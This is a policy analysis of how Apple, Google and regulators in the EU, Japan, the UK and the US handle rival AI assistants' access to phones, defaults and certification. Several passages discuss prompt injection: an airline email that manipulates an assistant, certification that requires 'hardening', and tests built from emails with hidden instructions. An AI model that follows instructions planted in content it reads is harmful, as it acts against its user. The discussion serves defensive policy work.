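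Suing is simpler when one company supplies the whole assistant. In May, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle an American class action over the late launch of the new Siri (MacRumors, 2026). The buyers didn't have to work out which company had caused the delay, because Apple had sold them the phones. However, that case was about a late product, and a court would find it much harder to trace a loss to one bad decision by an assistant.

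### Apple's alternative: an agent inside the system

Apple suggests giving rival assistants some access through an agent that the platform owner builds into the operating system. This agent would fetch data and carry out actions for them. In June, Apple named its own version the Trusted System Agent.

The flight request would presumably work as follows. The user presses the button and her chosen assistant opens. Its model identifies the need for the arrival time and sends the system agent a request in ordinary language. The agent searches her mail and selects how much to return, which might be the whole email or only the time. The outside assistant then writes the text message and sends it to the agent for delivery. The agent checks the request against what the user wanted, prompts her to confirm if necessary, and has the message sent.

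This is almost the reverse of delegation, because the rival would run the conversation but depend on Apple's software for every sensitive step. Apple seems to have part of the necessary software already, since the Model Delegation hook in iOS 27 lets Claude hand work back to Siri.

A rival would gain a lot compared with today. Apple promises that users could call up the rival's assistant in the same ways as the platform owner's, and that it would have the same presence on the screen. The rival would not have to write its own code for operating the phone, which would help small companies most. It would also hold less private data, so a break-in at its servers would do less harm.

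But a rival assistant would lose control over the parts of the job where assistants differ most. If Apple's agent mistakenly returns last year's booking, the rival gives the wrong arrival time under its own name and can't search the mailbox to correct it. A rival that invents a new use for the phone has to wait until Apple's agent supports it. Apple could also learn what its competitors' customers ask for, unless it designs the agent to prevent that. Apple says developers would compete on the quality of their AI and on user experience, but finding the right email is a large part of an assistant's quality.

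Much would therefore depend on whether Siri had to use the same agent. If it did, every delay or refusal would annoy Apple's own customers, and Apple would have a reason to fix it. Apple says rivals would get the same features and capabilities as Siri AI. But in its submission, Apple calls it a "false equivalence" to vet the platform owner and other developers the same way, which suggests that it expects to treat its own assistant differently.

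The agent would also need protection. Apple calls it "AI-native", so it would presumably run on a language model, and a prompt injection in the airline's email could manipulate it just as it could manipulate ChatGPT. Apple could make the agent safer with fixed rules, such as requiring the user's approval before a payment, but the operating system could apply many of the same rules to a rival with direct access. The agent's real advantage is that it can keep the rival from seeing most of the mailbox.

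### The model suppliers' version

Companies that supply models have a similar argument, because they test a model with certain instructions, tools and safeguards, and another company's assistant may replace all of them. When pdfu ran GPT-5.6 inside Siri, the model used Apple's instructions and tools, which OpenAI may never have tested it with. If the model had texted the wrong person, many users would have blamed OpenAI.

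Apple makes this argument on Google's behalf. The draft would have required Google to let other developers use the small model built into Android phones. Apple saw nothing in the draft that would allow Google to cut off a developer who abused the model. Apple gives the example of "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people and which the EU's institutions want to ban. It adds that suppliers have legal duties to make their models safe and need terms of use to fulfil those duties.

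A supplier should be able to cut off someone who makes such images, but suppliers also write terms for commercial reasons. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of models released for download in 2025, requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time to ask Meta for permission, which Meta may refuse. This applies to the largest platform owners, however safe their assistants are. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting customers use their ordinary Claude subscriptions through OpenClaw and similar outside tools, saying that it had not designed the subscriptions for such heavy use. Customers could still connect Claude to OpenClaw by paying for the extra use, which did not make the assistant any safer.

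Such terms limit users' freedom even where the platform owner doesn't. If Apple let users replace the model behind Siri, they could choose only from suppliers willing to take part, at whatever price those suppliers set.

### The dispute over Siri AI in Europe

Apple acted on its argument less than four weeks after its submission. On 8 June 2026, the day it presented Siri AI, it announced that iPhones and iPads in the European Union would not get the assistant with iOS 27. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), European users could have it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, but not on the Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone that runs Siri AI. Apple gave no date for a later launch. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, pointed out that Europeans had already waited longer than Americans for Apple's first set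 of AI features.

Apple blamed the Commission's "extreme interpretation" of the DMA. According to Apple, the Commission wanted any virtual assistant to have direct access to private data and control over other apps from the day Siri AI launched. Apple had instead offered to launch Siri AI in Europe at once and gradually introduce the Trusted System Agent for rivals over 18 months. The Commission rejected this and all of Apple's other proposals.

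The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave a different account the next day. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reported him as saying that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption "instead of trying to find a suitable, compliant solution", and that during that time no other AI agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. He compared Apple to a driver who asks the police for an exemption from the speed limit. He also said that Apple had failed to develop solutions that met the EU's privacy and security standards, according to MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026). In Il Sole 24 Ore's summary, the Commission claimed that Apple wanted its own assistant on the market before rivals could compete effectively.

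Apple and the Commission agree that Siri AI would have launched first and that rivals would have had to wait up to 18 months for equal access. Apple considers this a reasonable schedule for difficult engineering, while the Commission considers it a year and a half of breaking the law. Apple didn't say in its announcement which functions rivals would have received early and which late. The order matters because a rival that got the mailbox and messages after three months would have been in a far better position than one that got them after 17.

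Apple's decision to launch on the Mac weakens its case, because the Mac is less restricted. With the user's permission, Mac programs have long been able to read files, record the screen and control other programs. Apple can answer that the Commission has not designated macOS under the DMA, so launching Siri AI there creates no new duty to rivals. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, also told an American court in 2021 that the Mac had more malware than Apple found acceptable. Still, Apple evidently thinks Siri AI is safe enough to run on a computer where other companies' programs can have deep access.

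The refusal hurt users. In a commentary published three days after the announcement, Markeviciute (2026) asked what measurable benefits the DMA had brought to consumers and founders. In this case it had brought very little so far, because European iPhone owners had neither Siri AI nor a rival with the access Siri AI would have had. A supporter of the DMA could answer that an 18-month lead for Apple might have harmed them more in the long run.

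On 30 June, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, spoke by video with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. An EU spokesperson called the exchange "constructive", but neither side gave any details. Stanciuc (2026) concluded in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* that they had probably agreed on very little. According to MacRumors, an official contrasted these talks with Google's case, in which the Commission had opened a formal consultation. The Commission has six months to adopt binding measures in formal proceedings of that kind, which it had already used to make Apple open iOS to other companies' headphones and smartwatches.

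By mid-August, the European Commission had published its side in its *EU Citizens Q&A*, which Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, compared with Apple's account. The Commission calls the claim that the DMA stopped the launch "incorrect". It says Apple only has to give other developers features equivalent to those it gives Siri, subject to the user's consent. According to the Commission, Apple asked for an exemption of "18+ months" but made no concrete proposal that would comply, and such a head start might have entrenched Apple's position in a new market. The Commission says talks will continue. It relies on user consent, the safeguard Apple had attacked in May, but does not explain how users should judge what they are agreeing to.

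*Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that in early October, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg described a further delay of about five months as the best case, which would bring Siri AI to Europe in March 2027 at the earliest. Gurman also saw the delay as a way for Apple to put pressure on the Commission.

Apple has been more flexible in China. Constantin (2026) reported in *Apple's first AI features reach China in December, after a two-year wait* that the company plans to launch its first AI features there in December 2026 after making several concessions, including a filter on model updates that is subject to government approval. China did not ask Apple to give rival assistants access to the phone, so the two cases aren't the same. But Apple has shown that it will change how its AI works when access to a large market depends on it.

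Apple made Siri AI available in more languages on 26 October. By mid-November, it had not announced a launch on European iPhones or iPads, so their owners almost certainly started December without Siri AI. Neither side has announced an agreement, and Apple has not said when it will release the Trusted System Agent.

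## Access with certification: the European Union's decision on Android

On 16 July 2026, while it was arguing with Apple over Siri AI, the European Commission adopted a binding decision on how Google must open Android to rival AI assistants. Rivals will get the system features that Gemini uses, but Google may require them to be certified before they get the most sensitive ones. The decision therefore falls between free choice and a single supplier. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device, so many people will be affected.

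### What Article 6(7) requires

The decision rests on Article 6(7) of the DMA, which requires a gatekeeper that controls an operating system to give other companies free and effective interoperability with the same hardware and software features that its own services use. The access required depends on what the gatekeeper's own services can use, not on a fixed list of phone capabilities, so Google must give ChatGPT the same access it gives Gemini.

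Under the article's one exception, a gatekeeper may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of its system, but it must justify them. Integrity means roughly that the system works as designed and nobody tampers with it, which is narrower than security or privacy in general. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary on the Android decision, quotes the Commission as saying that legislators considered letting gatekeepers also rely on cybersecurity and data protection, but decided against it.

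The article is short and leaves much open to dispute, so the DMA lets the Commission specify what a particular company must do. The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026) describes this procedure. The Commission opened the case on 27 January, published draft measures on 27 April and took comments until 13 May. In this procedure, it did not have to decide whether Google had broken the law, and it could not impose a fine. But the measures are binding, and a company that ignores them risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

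### Eleven features in four groups

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), a set of questions and answers on the decision, lists 11 features. They fall into the groups that Scott Morton also used: invocation, context, actions and resources.

| Group | Feature | Example | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | Asking a rival assistant about what is on the screen | No |
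| Invocation | Wake word | Calling an assistant while cooking, with the display off | No |
| Context | Central store of app data | Searching several apps' data at once | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Showing a flight booking number during a phone call | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Recognising an object through the camera | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | Sending a message through the user's messaging app | Yes |
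| Actions | Screen automation | Ordering the items on a shopping list in a supermarket's app | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Turning on "do not disturb" | Yes |
| Resources | Google's on-device models | Summarising a text without an internet connection | No |
| Resources | Rivals' on-device models | Installing a company's own speech model on the phone | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Finishing a task while the screen is off | No |

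*Keeping the Gate* counts 12 features, apparently because it lists access to Google's own apps separately. The Commission includes that access under structured integration.

One of the two main ways for an assistant to act in other apps is structured integration, in which an app's developer declares certain tasks, such as "create a note", and the assistant calls them directly. Android's version, App Functions, resembles Apple's App Intents. The developer and the user both decide what to make available. Google has to open eight of its own apps in this way, including Gmail, Calendar, Maps and Messages.

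With screen automation, the assistant opens an app in a separate virtual window and taps through it as a person would, while the user does something else. This could let it use apps whose developers have declared no tasks, but it also lets a hijacked assistant do much more damage.

Google must provide all 11 features free of charge on every Android phone, including those from other manufacturers, and may not add unnecessary steps for users of rival assistants. When Gemini gains a new capability within one of these features, rivals must get it at the same time. Google also can't reserve a feature for the default assistant, as it did with the central store of app data, so someone could keep Gemini as the default and still let Claude search her mail.

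Phone makers can still pre-install an assistant, choose the default and sell that placement. They don't have to add hardware, so always-on wake words will work only on phones that already have the necessary chip.

### How an assistant gets certified

Google writes the certification terms. It must publish a draft by 1 February 2027, so that other companies and the Commission can comment, and publish the final terms and start accepting applications by 1 May 2027. The features must ship with Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. The April draft of the decision had set deadlines in early 2027.

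*Keeping the Gate* quotes some of the conditions that Google may include. Google may require an assistant to have advanced reasoning that lets it interpret the user's intent and act on it autonomously, and to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which would include prompt injection. It may also require the developer to keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have procedures for testing the assistant's resilience. Google must not add commercial conditions, and its criteria must be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory.

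A developer then applies to Google or to a "trusted certification authority", an outside body that Google has approved. The assessment must be completed within four weeks of receiving the application. An assistant that passes becomes a "Qualified AI assistant" and gets the restricted features. Services that don't use AI can apply through a separate process. A developer whose application fails can appeal to a body that Google appoints. Google can also revoke a certificate, or temporarily suspend an assistant if Google has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users immediate and serious harm.

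Suppose a user who has installed Claude on an Android phone in late 2027 asks it to find the flight email and text her sister. Without certification, Claude could answer to its own wake word and, with her consent, hear her and see her screen. But it would have no right to search the central store for the airline's email or to send the text through App Functions. With certification, it could do both, provided the mail app shares its data with assistants and the user agrees.

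The hardening requirement will be the most difficult condition to apply. All 13 leading models in the study Apple cited were vulnerable to prompt injection, so no certifier can demand immunity. Someone has to decide how often an assistant may follow a planted instruction and still be certified. If the terms are to be non-discriminatory, Gemini should have to meet the same standard.

Certificates can also go out of date. The companies behind assistants replace their models every few months, and some, like Brave, let users pick from several. A certifier who tested an assistant with one model knows little about how it behaves with another. The Commission's questions and answers don't cover this, so Google will have to address it in its draft terms. Waiting four weeks to certify each new model would be a long delay for a company whose competitor owns the operating system, but without recertification,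 the certificate may no longer describe the assistant people are using.

### Which parts a user could swap

The decision is mainly about replacing the assistant. A user will be able to install a rival, call it up as easily as Gemini and give it comparable access to her data and apps. The decision also helps her swap tools, because the assistant can work with her preferred email app instead of Google's.

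The decision gives the rights over models to developers. A company that makes an assistant may run it on its own model in the cloud, install a model on the phone or use Gemini Nano, the small model built into many Android phones. Google must give rivals equal access to Gemini Nano because that model is part of the operating system. A developer that installs a model may also let other apps use it.

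The Commission's explanation does not require Google to let users put another model inside Gemini. The features are part of Android, whereas Gemini's planning instructions and choice of model are part of Google's own assistant. Google could use a rival's shared model in Gemini but does not have to. Someone who likes Gemini's interface and memory but prefers Claude's answers will have to switch to Claude altogether. Being able to switch is enough for the competition argument, which is that rival assistants should have equal access.

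Delegation is also missing, though users will get something similar in 2028. With several wake words active at once, a person could ask one assistant for music and another for help with her mail. She would choose the assistant for each task herself, as an orchestrator otherwise would, and neither assistant would necessarily know what she had told the other.

### The complaint that Google keeps control

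*Keeping the Gate* argues that the final decision gives Google back much of the control that the April draft had taken away. An assistant perceives and acts through the five restricted features, so a rival can't match Gemini until it has the certificate. Phrases such as "advanced reasoning capabilities" have no agreed measure. Outside bodies may certify assistants, but Google approves those bodies and appoints the one that hears appeals.

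The commentary also finds the decision inconsistent with the one the Commission issued to Apple in March 2025. In that decision, which dealt with connected devices such as headphones and smartwatches, the Commission said that the choice of who benefits from interoperability "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". It also rejected trust as a criterion, because outsiders can't verify a company's judgement that a competitor is untrustworthy. Yet the conditions for Android include the developer's own policies and diligence, which is very close to requiring that Google trust the developer.

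The best answer, which the commentary suggests, is that the Commission probably regards AI agents as riskier than accessories. That view is reasonable, because an agent can open the user's apps and follow instructions it found in an email, which a smartwatch that shows notifications doesn't do. If a hijacked assistant can change system settings or operate other apps, checking it beforehand is easier to justify as protecting integrity than checking headphones is.

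But this only justifies having a check, not having Google write the terms and choose who hears the appeals. The Commission limited Google's discretion with the four-week deadline, the public consultation on the terms and the requirement for objective criteria. These limits will work much better if the final terms contain tests that anyone can repeat, such as a fixed set of emails with hidden instructions and a maximum failure rate. If the terms only repeat the phrase "adequately hardened", a rejected company will struggle to prove that Google was unfair.

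The power to suspend an assistant raises a similar problem. If an attacker has taken over an assistant with access to thousands of phones, somebody has to be able to cut it off within hours, and Google is best placed to do it. However, a small rival could lose many of its users if its assistant were suspended by mistake. The commentary points out that Play Protect, Google's existing system for disabling harmful apps, has a record of false alarms. A fast appeal to someone independent of Google would address most of this concern.

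Outsiders will also find it harder to follow Google's progress. The draft would have made Google supply public versions of its monthly and half-yearly reports, among others. The final decision automatically requires a public version only of the final report on each feature, and the Commission has to ask for the rest. In several places, the Commission also replaced a required application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to call another, with a description of the result it wants. A developer can test an API and report that it doesn't work, but would find it harder to prove that Claude's access is less effective than Gemini's. But assistants change quickly, and an interface that the Commission fixed in 2026 might be obsolete by the time the first rival used it.

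Scott Morton asked for access "equivalent to gatekeepers' access" in a paper for Bruegel (2026), written before the final decision. The decision as written should give certified assistants that access. It will not be clear until after May 2027 whether an honest developer can get certified without much cost or delay.

### The complaint that access is still too wide

Google thinks the Commission has left it too little control. Kleidermacher and Liderman, who run security and privacy for Android, replied to the decision on 5 August in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (2026). They welcome the idea of certification but object to three parts of the Commission's design.

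Their first objection is that certification doesn't cover ambient data, the live stream from the microphone, camera and screen. Google would have to offer this data to any app, and they warn of "continuous, hidden background access". The word "hidden" seems too strong, since the Commission says rivals get the data under the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google. But the omission is hard to defend on privacy grounds. An assistant needs a certificate to search the user's mail but not to watch the screen while she reads it. The people in Wu's survey granted far too many permissions, so user consent is a weak safeguard.

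They also object to a bypass. They say the Commission requires Google to let users grant restricted features, even screen automation, to an app that has no certificate. The Commission doesn't mention such an option in its questions and answers. If Google describes the requirement correctly, Google would have less power over its rivals, because users could still grant these features to an assistant it had rejected. But a scammer could also use the bypass, and might talk a victim through the settings over the phone. Making the bypass take several days to come into effect would make such a call much less useful, with little inconvenience to someone who wanted a particular assistant.

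Third, Kleidermacher and Liderman object that an app could get access through the outside certifiers "without any oversight by Google". They want Google to have the final say on approval, suspension and revocation. *Keeping the Gate* reports that Google already approves the certifiers and can suspend assistants and revoke certificates. Both accounts can be true if Google chooses the certifiers but can't overrule their approval of a particular assistant. Google is then asking for the power to reject an assistant that an independent body has found safe. It makes sense to consult Google, which knows about attacks on Android, but not to give it a veto, since it also sells Gemini.

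Twelve outside experts signed Google's statement, including people from the security firms NCC Group and NowSecure. At least four work for companies that test or certify products, such as DEKRA and SGS, and so might earn money from a stricter scheme, though that doesn't make them wrong. In June, before the final decision, DEKRA argued that opening such powerful functions under the DMA conflicts with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, because the act aims to minimize a device's exposure to attack. The Commission replies that the act still applies to everyone. Gemini already exposes phones to the same kinds of attack, but each additional assistant gives attackers another company to break into.

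Other critics wanted a narrower decision. *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, criticised even the draft measures on the home button and wake words, which the final decision leaves outside certification. Apple had asked that developers show they need sensitive functions before getting them, and the conditions on what an assistant must be able to do partly meet that request. Those conditions should exclude the simple game in Apple's example, unless its player uses the bypass.

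Google also says Android is already open enough. Kleidermacher and Liderman point out that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day, and that phone makers give deeper access to AI companies they have vetted. But those apps run in sandboxes and can't do what Gemini does. Under those arrangements with vetted companies, the phone maker picks the assistant, and a user who wants a different one has to buy another phone.

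On 28 September, Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision and also challenged a companion decision on sharing search data, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reported Google's argument that Android is already open to other services. Google also asked the court to suspend the order while the case continues, but its spokesperson, quoted in The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), justified this only for the search data, saying that such measures are for cases that risk serious harm. If Google did leave Android out of that request, it will have to keep working towards August 2027 while the judges consider the case. The omission would also make it harder to believe that the changes to Android are as dangerous as Google's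 security team suggests, although Google may have thought it could not win a suspension when the features were almost a year away.

### Whether rivals will use the access

Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a post on an American technology blog, predicts that Google's work will most likely go unused because no major assistant will adopt features that exist only on Android and only in the EU. The DMA similarly led Apple to build a complex set of interfaces for rival browser engines, the software that turns a web page's code into what appears on screen, but no company has released a rival engine for iOS. ChatGPT and Claude also have plenty of users without deeper access to phones.

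The comparison is imperfect. A company that brings its own engine to the iPhone has to maintain a separate browser for one region, and most users would hardly notice the difference. An assistant that can find an email and send a text lets its developer offer something new. OpenAI and Anthropic already want their products to carry out tasks for people, and connecting an existing assistant to App Functions is probably much less work than porting a browser engine. A European company such as Mistral has another reason to build for its home market. Still, certification adds to the cost, and a company that has to satisfy Google's terms for one region may wait to see whether others do it first.

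### A stricter version with two tiers

*The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from the free-market think tank network EPICENTER, proposed another form of conditional access in April, before the Commission adopted its decision. Every developer would get ordinary app-level access, while deep access to the system would require certification under the Cyber Resilience Act. Access to search data would require compliance with the EU's privacy law.

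The Commission's decision also has tiers, but it sets them feature by feature and lets Google write the conditions. EPICENTER's version would base the conditions on a public law that applies to Gemini as much as to its rivals, and so would answer the main complaint in *Keeping the Gate*. It could also close the gap that Google complains about, if continuous access to the microphone and screen counted as deep access.

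But the Cyber Resilience Act isn't ready for this purpose. The act's main duties, as adopted in 2024, apply from 11 December 2027, four months after Google has to open the features. The act also lets the makers of most products assess their own compliance, so a certificate might mean only that the developer had checked its own work. And it covers secure design, repairs and updates for digital products in general. The European standards body ETSI published basic security requirements for AI systems in December 2025, but Kleidermacher and Liderman note that these do not yet address the threats specific to agents.

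That last problem affects every version of certification, including the Commission's. A certifier can check whether a company encrypts its data or repairs faults quickly, but there is no agreed test yet of whether an assistant is safe enough to read a stranger's email and then act in the user's apps. A sensible scheme could start with what certifiers can measure and restrict the riskiest actions until they can measure more. For instance, an assistant might get access to mail search and text messages first, and to screen automation in a banking app only later.

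### How far the law reaches

The Android decision covers assistants only through the operating system, since the Commission has never designated an assistant. If it designated Gemini, Article 6(7) would also apply to features that Google controls through the assistant. That might give a model supplier grounds to ask for access to Gemini's own tools, though it is far from clear whether the supplier could demand a place inside Gemini. Designation would also trigger Article 6(3), which gives users a choice screen for assistants.

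An assistant normally qualifies as a gatekeeper's service if its owner is large enough and the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The owner does not need to have a phone platform, so ChatGPT could in principle qualify too. OpenAI might then have to open features of ChatGPT to others, which would partly address the worry that lock-in will move from the phone to the assistant.

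The decision also doesn't bind Apple. The Commission would have to open a separate case to write equally detailed measures for the iPhone. Apple would probably ask for at least the certification that Google got, and the Commission would find it hard to explain why rival assistants needed less checking on the iPhone than on Android.

### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan regulates the same companies under its Mobile Software Competition Act, which took full effect on 18 December 2025. Apple and Google may not prevent other developers from using operating system functions with the same performance as their own apps. The exceptions are wider than in the EU, where a platform owner has to show a threat to system integrity. In Japan, it can rely directly on cybersecurity, user privacy or the protection of children.

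The most visible result so far is that iPhone users in Japan can choose which voice app the side button opens. This lets them invoke a rival assistant but doesn't give it access to context or actions. The European decision would help a rival far more, but Japanese users got this choice more than a year and a half before Google's deadline in Europe.

In the UK, a 2024 law allows the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to give a company "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then write rules for it. The status alone does not require the company to open anything. In October 2025, the CMA gave it to Apple and Google for their mobile platforms, which allows the CMA to write rules on access to iOS and Android. In February 2026, it announced commitments that Apple had offered, including a process for developers to request access to iOS functions. Developers of assistants can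 use such a process, but being able to request access is much weaker than having a right to 11 named features by a fixed date.

The CMA also gave Google this status in search. It included the AI-written answers in Google's search results but left out the Gemini assistant. The CMA said it would review that choice as people's habits changed.

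## What the Google search rulings found about defaults

The European, Japanese and British rules are all based on the assumption that people mostly use the service their phone comes with. An American judge has tested that assumption at length for search engines, though no court has done so for assistants. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta held in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally monopolised general search and the text advertisements that appear with the results. Google did this through exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024). Both sides have appealed.

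### How Google became the default almost everywhere

Most people search from the bar at the top of the browser or a search box on the phone's home screen, and the default search engine there gets the queries of everyone who leaves the settings alone. The judge found that many users don't know they have a default search engine or that they can change it. Those who do know may give up because of "choice friction", the effort of finding the right setting or installing another app.

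The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, recounts these findings in detail. The brief is one side's argument, but the department says Google doesn't challenge many of the facts it relies on.

Apple's first licence for Google search let it offer other search engines. In 2005, Google worried that Yahoo might replace it and began paying Apple a share of its advertising revenue to be the only default in the Safari browser. Apple asked in 2009 and 2012 for the freedom to pick another default and still be paid, but Google refused both times. In 2022, Google paid Apple $20 billion.

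On Android, Google secured default placement through its app store as well as payments. Phone makers got the Play Store free, but had to put Google's search box on the home screen and preinstall Chrome, which uses Google search. They could add a second browser or search box, but only Samsung did, because phone makers think duplicate apps annoy customers. Under separate contracts, Google shared revenue with Samsung, Motorola and the three big American carriers, which agreed not to preinstall or promote rival search services. Google's payments to all its partners reached $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times its other search costs combined.

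About half of all American search queries went through places these contracts covered. Another 20% came from copies of Chrome that users had downloaded themselves. Google had 89% of the market overall and nearly 95% on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had 6% of queries overall and 1.3% on mobile.

### From defaults to better results

The judge's main concern was how these contracts affected the quality of rival search engines. A search engine records which result users click, how long they stay on the results page and whether they come back to try another link. It uses this information to interpret misspelled queries, rank results and decide which pages to index. Better results attract more users and more advertising revenue, which Google can spend on the next round of default contracts.

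Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. It trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, which Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect. Neeva, a start-up co-founded by a former Google executive, built its own index and could answer 60% of queries without outside help. It closed within four years of launching its search engine, partly because it couldn't get good placement on devices. Google's payments also gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine.

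For liability, American law required only that Google's contracts reasonably appear capable of contributing significantly to its monopoly. The judge did not find that they were the only reason for Google's success, and he found the evidence of causation too weak to justify making Google sell Chrome. The liability ruling therefore establishes that defaults matter a good deal, but not how many people would use something else without them.

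### How much the default decides

Microsoft's Edge browser comes with Windows and uses Bing by default, and Bing gets 80% of the searches people make in Edge. But Google gets 80% of all searches on Windows computers, so at most a quarter of Windows searches can happen in Edge. Most of the rest happen in Chrome, which people have to download.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Brief of Law & Economics Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports Google, treats these downloads as evidence that people prefer Google's search engine. The downloads do show that many people will replace a program that came with their computer. But Google is Chrome's default search engine, so someone may install Chrome because she likes the browser and never think about the search engine.

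Firefox provides a cleaner comparison because the browser stayed the same. When Mozilla changed the default from Google to Bing in 2016, Bing kept only 42% of searches by the twelfth day. Most searches had gone back to Google, but Bing's share was still seven times its overall share.

The brief for Google also relies on iPhone data. About 65% of searches on Apple devices go through the Safari default, yet only 5.1% of all iPhone searches use a search engine other than Google. Even if all of those were made outside the Safari default, Google would have roughly 85% of the searches made outside it. Lee-Anne Mulholland, a Google vice-president, also writes in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026) that people use Google "because they want to, not because they're forced to".

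The Justice Department answers that the contracts helped create this preference, because they gave Google the data to improve and made its name familiar. But according to the brief for Google, the company already had 80% of American queries in 2009, before the contracts in dispute. That is a good point about Google's early success, though Google had been paying for the Safari default since 2005. Microsoft also made mistakes. The judge found that it was slow to develop mobile search and never caught up. One of its executives testified that investing in mobile quality made no economic sense without a firmer guarantee of distribution.

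Defaults can change what people use even when most of them have a clear favourite. The government's own economist calculated that replacing the defaults under Google's Android contracts with a choice screen would move less than 1% of the American market to Google's rivals. The judge also cited a study in which banning payments for defaults would make Google's share fall significantly. These estimates can both be right because most people pick Google when shown a choice screen, but if Google can't pay, phone makers may sell the default to someone else, and many users will accept whatever they get.

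A European case about phones also suggests that people tend to stay with the default search engine. In July 2018, the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for requiring phone makers to preinstall Google Search and Chrome if they wanted the Play Store. The Commission found that in 2016, people made more than 95% of their searches on Google on Android phones, but less than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Bing. The two groups of users may have differed in other ways, but probably not enough to explain such a wide gap. In 2022, the EU's General Court found errors in the Commission's analysis of payments for exclusive preinstallation and rejected that part of the decision. It upheld most of the rest and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The EU's highest court dismissed Google's appeal in July 2026. The case is therefore a much stronger precedent against tying apps together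 than against paying for defaults.

### Why the remedies cover Gemini

Judge Mehta issued his opinion on remedies in September 2025 and the final judgment in December. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) describes the result as a six-year framework. The framework covers Gemini and Google's other generative AI products, although the 2024 ruling did not find that Google had broken the law with them.

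Chatbots hardly featured in the 2023 trial, but by the 2025 remedies hearing they had become the most plausible threat to Google's search business. The judge heard that a chatbot connected to a search index does much the same job as a search engine. He feared that Google would use "the same anticompetitive playbook" to protect itself from these rivals. American courts may also restrain other conduct of the type they found unlawful, so that a company can't repeat it with its next product.

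The scholars supporting Google object that nothing connects the old contracts to AI. They point out that the judge called the AI field highly competitive, and argue that if chatbots are thriving without Google's data, his theory that rivals need such data must be wrong. This argument is stronger against his order that Google share search data with AI companies than against the restrictions on contracts. Google itself had proposed that those restrictions cover its AI products.

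The restrictions affect Gemini as follows:

| What Google may not do | What this means for a phone maker such as Samsung |
|---|---|
| Pay a partner to exclude rival AI products | Samsung can preinstall ChatGPT alongside Gemini |
| License one app only if the partner also takes another | Samsung can have the Play Store without Gemini |
| Make payment for one app depend on placing another | Samsung can earn money from Google search and give the assistant's place to a rival |
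| Make payment for one device or access point depend on another | Samsung can choose Gemini for one model and a rival for the next |
| Sign a default contract for more than a year | Samsung can consider other offers every year |

The rule on access points lets a phone maker set defaults for the search box, the browser and the assistant separately. Apple can choose one search engine for ordinary browsing in Safari and another for private browsing, without losing Google's payments for the first. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) noted that yearly renegotiation gives AI companies in particular a regular chance to compete for the best placements.

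### Why Google may still pay for defaults

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, Google may keep paying for default placement if the payments don't depend on exclusivity and the contracts last no more than a year. The government had asked for a ban on such payments. The judge agreed that a ban could help restore competition, but he refused it because it might harm others.

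Apple, Samsung and Mozilla would lose money, and he thought this might lead to higher prices or worse products in the markets for phones and browsers, though he admitted he couldn't predict this with any certainty. The study that expected Google's share to fall also found that users would be considerably worse off, since most of them prefer Google. But it didn't estimate how much they might gain in the long run if competition improved search engines.

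The rise of AI also made the payments easier for the judge to accept, because companies such as OpenAI have far more money than Google's older search rivals and might be able to bid against Google. He said he would reconsider banning the payments if the other remedies failed to restore competition.

In a brief, the economists and technology scholars Cooper, Fletcher, Gaynor and colleagues (2026) expect Google to keep winning defaults because a monopolist has more to lose from competition than a newcomer has to gain. Suppose Google earns $10 billion a year from a group of phones while it has no serious rival there. If a newcomer wins the default, competition lowers total profit, leaving Google with $5 billion and the newcomer with $3 billion. Google would pay up to $5 billion to prevent this, but the newcomer would pay at most $3 billion, even if its product is better.

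The argument is convincing for a company that wants only to earn money from search. It is weaker for OpenAI, whose investors may accept years of losses to put its assistant on hundreds of millions of phones. A company that also sells subscriptions may value a new user more than a search engine would. This makes the outcome of a bidding war less certain than it was with Bing, though OpenAI might still lose.

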